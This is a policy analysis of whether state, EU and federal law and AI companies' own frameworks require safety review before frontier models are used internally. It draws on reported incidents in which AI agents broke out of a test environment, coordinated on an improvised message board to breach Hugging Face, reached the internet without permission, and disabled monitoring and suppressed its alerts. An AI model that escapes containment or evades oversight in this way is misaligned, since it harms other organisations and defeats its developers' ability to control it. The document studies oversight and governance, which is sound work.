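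Critics think the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the internal Slack. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

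These assessments are good evidence that outsiders can review unreleased models. But OpenAI chose the assessors, agreed the scope with them and selects the models they see. A developer that withholds a model without such an arrangement may face no outside review. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that even Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the breach.

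### The case for leaving internal use alone

There are good reasons to treat a staff-only model more lightly than a public one. It has far fewer users, and the company knows who they are, can log what they do and can dismiss anyone who abuses the model. These differences mainly reduce the risk of misuse. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms by malicious customers.

The incidents undermine this argument for harm that a model causes by its own actions, but they barely affect it for misuse, since none of the accounts describes a malicious user. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the improvised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. No customer was involved, and OpenAI's staff had only meant to run a test, so vetting them would have made no difference.

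Internal use also allows closer monitoring in principle, because a developer can watch a model's every action on its own systems and switch it off without consulting anyone. But OpenAI was watching the models behind the Hugging Face breach less closely than the ones it sold. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but they were not in place during the evaluation. Monitoring raised alarms in June and early July, but staff underestimated what they had found.

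OpenAI has improved its controls since then. IT之家 describes a new system that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The case for relying on internal monitoring is therefore stronger than it was in July, though the September incident happened after two months of work on the problem. It is debatable how reassuring that incident is, since the model still got out, but its internet access was limited and OpenAI responded by halting its most capable models.

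The need for testing is a harder objection to answer. Nobody can assess a model without running it, often with the safeguards off, so a rule that barred all use before a review would also bar the tests the review depends on. It could make people less safe, because developers would know less about their own models. OpenAI was running the Hugging Face evaluation to find out what safeguards its models would need.

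However, this is an argument against demanding test results too early, and a review before a dangerous test could use other evidence. It could examine how well the test environment contains the model, whether someone is monitoring the run, who has the authority to stop it, and how the model behaved in training. By late June, OpenAI had records of agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. An outside reviewer with those records might have stopped the evaluation. But the on-call staff who investigated on 27 June also knew about the message board and let the run continue.

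## Which laws reach models used only inside the developer?

A hypothetical American developer trains a model and never offers it to anyone outside the company. Staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use it every day to write code, find security flaws and plan experiments. The company earns more than $500 million a year and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model, so it exceeds the limits in the California and New York laws. The European computing limit for the strictest duties is ten times lower.

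Several laws apply, or may apply, to a model used only inside its developer. They mainly require the developer to assess the risks and send officials a summary. None clearly requires the company to get permission before staff start using the model, and some of the most detailed duties begin only when someone outside the company gets access.

It is often hard to tell whether a duty applies. Kwon and Casper attribute this to three problems, all of which apply to the imagined model: research exemptions with vague boundaries, definitions of deployment that may leave out internal use, and rules that let companies set their own thresholds.

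### California SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it treats a developer as deploying a frontier model when it lets someone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The imagined developer has therefore not deployed its model, and would not do so by giving an outside group access for testing. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, so a model used only by its staff does not trigger this requirement.

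The law deals with internal use separately, by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to growing concern about systems that evade their controls.

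Unlike most AI rules, SB 53 ties a review to a step that happens entirely inside the company, but the company largely decides what the review involves. While the bill was pending, an analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer can more easily avoid them by adopting an undemanding framework.

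Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using a model, the amount of computing power or the importance of the work, and these readings can give different dates on which the same model counts as extensively used. Mythos Preview is an easy case, since staff throughout the company were soon using it. A model that ten engineers use to run thousands of agents overnight is harder to classify, since it has few users but does a huge amount of work. OpenAI could argue that the research prototype behind the Hugging Face breach was only ever under test. Until the state or a court settles the meaning, each developer can choose the reading that suits it. More than a year after the law passed, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, was still discussing the choices California faces in implementing it.

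The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another schedule the developer sets out in writing, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*, an unofficial digest. The office receives them through a confidential channel, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*, so the public does not see them.

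The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer reports the assessments it has made and its own framework determines which ones it has to make. The summary may also arrive late. If Anthropic had sent one the day before Mythos Preview entered internal use, the next would have been due around 23 May, more than six weeks after outside partners got access. Officials would have read a summary without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in the law that provides for an independent check of it.

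Incident reports are faster and must state whether internal use was involved, but few incidents require one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists, among the events a large developer must report within 15 days of discovery, harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No account of the Hugging Face breach describes harm on that scale, or any injury.

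One category in the statute requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach arguably qualified, since OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and not their honesty. But escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception, and a developer would have good grounds for reading the category narrowly. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the breach and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake.

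Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have dealt with internal use more directly by making developers assess a model before using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. It would also have prohibited such use if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The imagined model would have needed an assessment before it did any practical work, however few people used it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

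### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation, and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's, including its definition of deployment as giving third parties access to a model.

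Under the 2025 text, the company would have deployed the imagined model on the first day of practical work and would have had to keep the risk within a legal limit, but under the amended text it has not deployed the model at all.

New York had not finished amending the Act when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, but the version they describe already had most of the features of California's law. It required a review before "extensive" internal use, a term neither text defines. It also required quarterly summaries of the risks, which go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

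The two states differ more in what officials can find out. New York requires large developers to register, so the office will know which companies to watch, although Kwon and Casper note that registration does not identify the models in use inside them. Developers there have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the New York text lacked California's protection for employees who report dangers, which is a serious gap for a staff-only model because employees may be the only people who know what it does.

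The Act is also limited to New York. The imagined developer probably meets this condition because it has staff there who use the model. A company that let only its Californian staff use a model could argue that the Act did not apply.

### Outside auditors in Illinois and California

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials compare a developer's summary with what happened inside the company. Illinois took a step towards this in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor with access to company records could discover a model used only inside the company.

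How much the audit requirement adds depends on the audit's scope and timing, which KTVU does not describe. If the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its published framework, the audit covers internal use only as far as the framework does. A yearly audit could also come months after staff have started using a model. Requiring a developer to hire an auditor does not by itself require staff to wait for the auditor's consent before using a model.

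The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. A company with millions of customers who might sue has good reason to want that protection, but it has little reason to seek certification for a model it uses only internally.

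A version of this approach appears to have become law. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Such a framework can make auditors more credible without requiring any particular audit.

The legislators behind SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not think state laws are enough for now. On 4 September, they jointly asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

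### The EU AI Act

Pistillo writes that whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment "remains an open question". The answer depends on the distinction between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the usable tool built around it, such as a coding assistant. The Act covers a company that places either on the EU market. It also covers a company that puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union".

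The argument for coverage starts from the premise that when staff in Dublin open the coding assistant, their employer has supplied an AI system for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a company's model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply. Because the imagined model is above the EU's compute limit, the developer would also have to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights.

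Pistillo also examines other ways the Act could apply. The Dublin office may itself count as a deployer established in the Union, or the system's output may be used in Europe even if the staff are in California. Either would bring the system under the Act, but the duties for the model would apply only after a further step. Kwon and Casper also read the Act as suggesting that a developer's own use of a system brings it within scope, and that building a model into a system brings the model within scope too.

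The Act has two research exemptions that might exclude the imagined model. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow. The imagined model also finds security flaws and writes code for products, so research is not its only purpose. Recital 25 supports a narrow reading because it keeps other systems within the Act even when people use them for research. A model used only to run AI experiments would be harder to classify. The developer could call the experiments scientific research, while a regulator could reply that their aim was a better commercial product.

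Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. If a company's own use counts as putting a system into service, the exemption ends when staff begin relying on the system for real work. Otherwise, it could last for as long as the model stays inside the company. Article 2(8) therefore can't settle whether the Act covers internal deployment, because the same question determines when the exemption ends. The exemption would be more useful to OpenAI for the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

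The Act's articles provide a strong argument against covering models used only inside the developer. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, which the Act defines in terms of supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a model to one's own staff does not look like supplying a market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Only Recital 97 supports covering internal use, and under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital is not binding and cannot override the articles.

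Recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The drafters would hardly have needed this exception if the Act excluded all internal use. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products, or generates training data for the company's next model, may well be essential to a service the company sells.

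The European Commission followed the recital in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Pistillo still considered the question open in May 2026. Under the Commission's approach, the Act probably covers the imagined model if it helps to build what the company sells in Europe, but probably does not cover a self-contained experiment in California.

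Even if the law covers a model used only internally, the developer would not need prior approval. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute limit. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which calls for a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report is due when the model is placed on the market, so for internal systems officials mainly have the more general framework. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which fits the imagined model well. Signatories also undertake to stop developing or using a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

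### Federal bills in the United States

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give officials more power than any of the state laws. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of the largest models would have to take part and provide code, data and model weights on request. These duties would apply from training onwards, so they would cover a developer that uses its model only internally.

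The bill's prohibition is much narrower. It bars a developer that has not complied from deploying its model, and deployment means giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill could not be enforced against a system used only inside the company, whatever its capabilities or risks. On their reading, the imagined developer could refuse to take part and let its staff keep using the model. Officials would also have to know which companies to ask.

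The bill tells evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control. Kwon and Casper observe that these risks closely match the conditions of internal deployment. Oddly, the drafters still relied on a ban that a company can avoid by not releasing the model.

The bill remained a proposal in mid-November 2026, when Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described legislators as still debating how to regulate AI. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

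Newer federal proposals rely more on outside scrutiny. Reuters mentions a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. According to AI Central, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill in September that would require developers to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and to undergo federal assessments. If the final text applies only to "products", it could exclude models that a developer never sells. AI Central adds that these proposals do not address the failures behind the Hugging Face breach, such as weak isolation of the test environment.

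Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among congressional offices. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from the company's head of federal affairs, who said the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the request. This is closer to a power of approval than anything in the state laws, but a court would act only after officials had learned about the model and brought a case. It would help with a staff-only model only if blocking covers internal use as well as release.

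The draft would also override some state law. Anthropic favours common federal standards for incident reporting and public disclosure of tests, and would leave states a role in whistleblower protection and liability. thezvi finds the draft's federal standard far too weak to justify overriding state law. The change could weaken oversight of internal models, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require some reporting on internal use and a federal replacement might impose duties only when a model is released.

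### California's case against OpenAI

California has used much older and more general laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

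The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that unsafe development and testing pose to the public. On this account, neither claim depends on a duty to assess or report internal use.

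SB 53 could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can rely on a breach of another statute. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. To rely on SB 53, the state would have to show that those policies were part of the published framework.

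The allegations include internal deployment. Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to address this kind of risk in their frameworks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models broke into Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

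The existing reporting duties give the state little information, as the dispute over evidence shows. The suit's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI. But California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company responded to his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If SB 53 had required reports on every serious loss of control, with or without an injury, the state might have had much of the subpoenaed information before it went to court.

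General law has an advantage over the newer statutes because the state does not have to show that a company deployed anything. A company can create a nuisance or mislead the public during training, testing or internal use. But general law does not set a time for a review, and the state sued four months after the breach. Bonta is asking for penalties, the surrender of profits and a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. That order could work as a standing rule on internal activity, but only for OpenAI.

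An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the suit's claims.

### Assessment, reporting and approval compared

The table applies each law or bill to the imagined staff-only model.

| Law or bill | Assessment before internal use | Reporting | Prior approval |
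|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Before "extensive" use, on terms set in the developer's own framework | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; narrow incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
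| Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026 | Third-party audit, but unclear whether it must come before internal use | Unclear | None reported |
| California SB 813, in its 2025 form | Voluntary certification by a private body | To the certifying body, if the developer applies | None |
| EU AI Act, model duties since 2 August 2025 | Required if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Notification, framework and serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office | None |
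| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Federal evaluation, with no enforcement against purely internal use | Code, data and weights to the Department of Energy on request | None for internal use; compliance required before release |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance law | None | None routinely, though the state can issue subpoenas | None, though a court can restrict the activity afterwards |

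## What do AI companies themselves require before internal use?

California and New York leave each developer to write its own framework, so the wording of a company's policy often determines whether it must review a model before staff use it. Twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks by December 2025, according to METR's comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, levels of tested or estimated ability at which stronger safeguards become due. A model can cross a threshold long before or after staff start using it, so a threshold alone does not guarantee a review at the start of internal use.

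OpenAI has given the clearest public account of a review before internal use. However, the account describes the company's practices, and its formal policy still has a different trigger.

### OpenAI's formal policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2) is the company's main policy on severe risks. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

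A model that reaches High also needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it, but it needs the fuller safeguards only before deployment. OpenAI seems to mean external deployment. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked what safety testing OpenAI required for broad internal deployment, the company cited only its rule for models that have reached Critical or that it expects to do so.

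According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The Critical rule did not apply to the research prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, at least by OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. So in July, OpenAI had a model capable of breaking into another company, but its policy did not yet require the full safeguards for a model it had no plans to release.

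OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. The policy is the framework that SB 53 requires, and it also summarises OpenAI's commitments under the EU code of practice. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but for internal models it covers only the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)".

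This is an approval for internal use, but the framework does not specify which internal models need it or how much use triggers it. The framework also does not fully cover misuse. For example, a helpful-only model that could help an employee plan a cyberattack, but showed no sign of evading oversight, could fall outside the framework while it was used only within the company.

### OpenAI's three stages

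OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in an isolated environment. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm because it does not yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend).

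Internal deployment begins when staff can use the model outside the isolated environment, for example in OpenAI's employee version of ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this much more dangerous because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems it uses to build and run its products. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring.

Before a model reaches this stage, OpenAI tests its alignment and its monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour. For example, a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff working with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. OpenAI also applies the filters against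 cyber and biological misuse that it uses in its public products. By default, staff who use Codex must also run a tool that checks for risky actions and refers them back to the user.

External deployment requires more tests, a published system card for the most advanced models, and outside testing for the most capable. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal deployment, so internal use provides some of the evidence for the release decision, as it did for Mythos Preview at Anthropic.

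The model's move out of the isolated environment triggers the first review. That move is much easier to date than "extensive" use, the trigger in the California and New York laws, because someone has to connect the model to new systems and the company's records should show when. The review is required even if only ten people will use the model and OpenAI has no plans to release it.

But an isolated model can still do practical work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and gave this as an example of why research needs strict controls. Staff kept the output, so the model was deployed by the usual distinction between testing and deployment. By OpenAI's definition it was still in research, and the review for internal deployment was not yet due. The review was also not yet due for the prototype behind the Hugging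 Face breach, which left isolation only by breaking out.

It is also unclear who approves internal use. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. If the group's involvement is optional, the team that built a model could strongly influence whether its colleagues start using it.

### Safety documentation before training continues

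On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", which would require a review earlier than this. The word "continuing" implies that a review could fall due during a run, so the developer could use evidence of how the model had behaved so far.

OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching those industries' rigour is hard for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

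OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the proposed practices into formal policy. But it had already done something similar in August, when it paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was holding back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

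In the same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a day before the account of the three stages, still assesses models against the High and Critical thresholds.

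OpenAI says it does more than its formal policy requires. It describes a review before any frontier model leaves isolation, but the main internal trigger in version 2 of the policy is still the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's most recent proposal again uses capability as the trigger. According to InfoCom, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested common standards that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set capability limit. They left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

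### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the 24-hour review

The rules described so far from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy include no comparable stage review. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss a "significantly more capable" model only if it releases the model. The regular risk reports can cover unreleased models such as Model 2, but they can appear long after staff have started using a model, and they do not require anyone's approval.

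Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of the policy, which METR quoted in December 2025. Under the policy in force earlier in 2025, high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Their involvement depended on how serious the risk was, not on whether staff had started using the model.

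The 24-hour review window for Mythos Preview went beyond the duty to publish. Its trigger was the model's entry into agentic tools, which is close to the point at which OpenAI now holds its review.

Anthropic added this window because of early signs that one model was unusually capable. The window is good evidence that a company can delay internal use for a review, even when staff are eager to use the model. But Anthropic presented it as a response to that model, not as a standing rule, so it is weak evidence that the company will do the same for its next model.

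### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, defines critical capability levels as those at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if the company does nothing to reduce it. These levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, when a model reaches an alert threshold set by the company, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a plan for dealing with the risk. This can happen during training, whether or not Google DeepMind intends to release the model.

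Version 3.0 also directly addresses internal use. Google DeepMind had previously reviewed safety cases before external launches. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced machine learning research abilities. The requirement therefore depends on both capability and scale. A model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at machine learning research would not need a review on this ground, even if the whole company used it. The term "large-scale" is as open to interpretation as "extensively" in SB 53.

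Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as METR quotes it, the trigger is the result of a risk assessment. If Meta finds that a model has reached the framework's critical threshold and cannot reduce the risk, it "will stop development", which would also end most internal use. But the framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and its thresholds are based on how far a model would enable someone to carry out an attack. A model that helped Meta automate its own research, or that acted without permission, would not clearly reach them.

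xAI's Risk Management Framework is the least definite. Its text outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's policy, but did not list it among those with conditions for halting development or a timetable for evaluations. On this evidence, no particular event had to lead to a review before xAI's staff used a model.

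| Developer | Policy or practice | Event that makes a review or safeguards due | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A model under development reaches the Critical threshold | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI | Three stages, described in November 2026 | A model leaves the isolated research environment | Unclear; the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision |
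| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, successor to version 2.2 | Release of a significantly more capable model, in addition to regular reports | Anthropic publishes; the duty requires no approval |
| Anthropic | 24-hour review of Mythos Preview | A model enters agentic internal tools | Research leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | A model reaches an alert threshold, or large-scale internal deployment of a model with advanced research abilities | Internal councils |
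| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as quoted in December 2025 | Meta finds that a model has reached the critical risk threshold | Meta |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as quoted in December 2025 | No specific event before internal use | xAI |

The policies in the table differ most for a capable model that staff use heavily but that is below the highest threshold. Model 2 may have been one. OpenAI's stage review would apply when the model left isolation. Google DeepMind's would apply only if the model was good enough at research, and Meta's policy might require nothing until an assessment found a critical risk.

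### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute surveyed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not Meta, and included three questions about internal deployment. The companies described their own practices. OpenAI answered before it had placed any model at the Critical level, so its replies don't reflect the changes it made after the Hugging Face breach.

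The institute first asked whether outside safety tests were done before or after broad internal deployment. Of the three companies that answered, one had completed them before and another only afterwards. The third had completed the outside tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) before broad internal use, but not necessarily the rest. The answers suggest that companies can complete outside tests first, at least for some models.

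The second question was how much safety testing each company required for broad internal deployment. One company had no formal risk management requirements for it, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. These answers were at opposite ends of the institute's scale, so the industry had no common practice that a regulator could have written into law.

The third question was about safeguards during internal use. Two companies said they restricted staff access to helpful-only models to limited periods and legitimate research needs. Only one said it logged all inputs and outputs of its internal models and kept the logs for at least 30 days. None selected the option of analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity. OpenAI now claims to monitor all use of frontier models during internal deployment, which is a considerable advance on these earlier answers.

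### Evidence that companies follow their own rules

There is some evidence that OpenAI's Critical threshold affected internal use. On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before Astra's release, the company concluded that the model might have reached the threshold. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. After the Hugging Face breach, it had also begun assessing individual research tasks before letting them resume, and many that involved Astra remained paused. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% additional computing. A company would be unlikely to accept the extra computing and paused research just for show, though the account of these measures comes from OpenAI itself.

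OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the update was still unfinished when Astra reached it. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update first, but the episode illustrates the problem with waiting to write a rule for dangerous models until such a model is close.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. In an incident on 20 September, monitors detected a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. The alert was genuine, so the pause seems to have come later than the rule intended. OpenAI may have first classified the alert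 as less serious, which would explain the delay but not excuse it.

OpenAI's system cards provide a little evidence of reviews before internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment and another on forecasting bad behaviour by simulating internal Codex traffic, much like the replayed records in the November account. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that the controls on internal use of GPT-6.2 resembled those on external use. But OpenAI publishes these cards at release, when it no longer matters to outsiders whether a test came before or after staff began using the model. A model that OpenAI holds back may never get a card. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

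The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November may provide better evidence, because Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use.

### What a company can change by itself

Each company writes its own policy, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework without outside consent. Anthropic could drop the 24-hour window without amending anything, because it introduced the window for only one model.

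The Frontier Governance Framework is somewhat harder to change. OpenAI's senior safety, security, legal and executive staff can propose amendments, and its lawyers oversee the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may not require their approval. The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore drop its approval requirement for internal use and tell the public up to a month later.

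Until OpenAI makes such a change, SB 53 requires it to follow the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework is binding under the law only where the Frontier Governance Framework incorporates it, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements in some respects. If OpenAI wrote its stage review into the Frontier Governance Framework, California's Attorney General could seek penalties when the company skipped a review. As long as the review appears only in a public description, the state would probably have to argue that the description misled people, as it already argues about OpenAI's statements on the safety of its testing.

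## Can compute and capability tests decide when a review is due?

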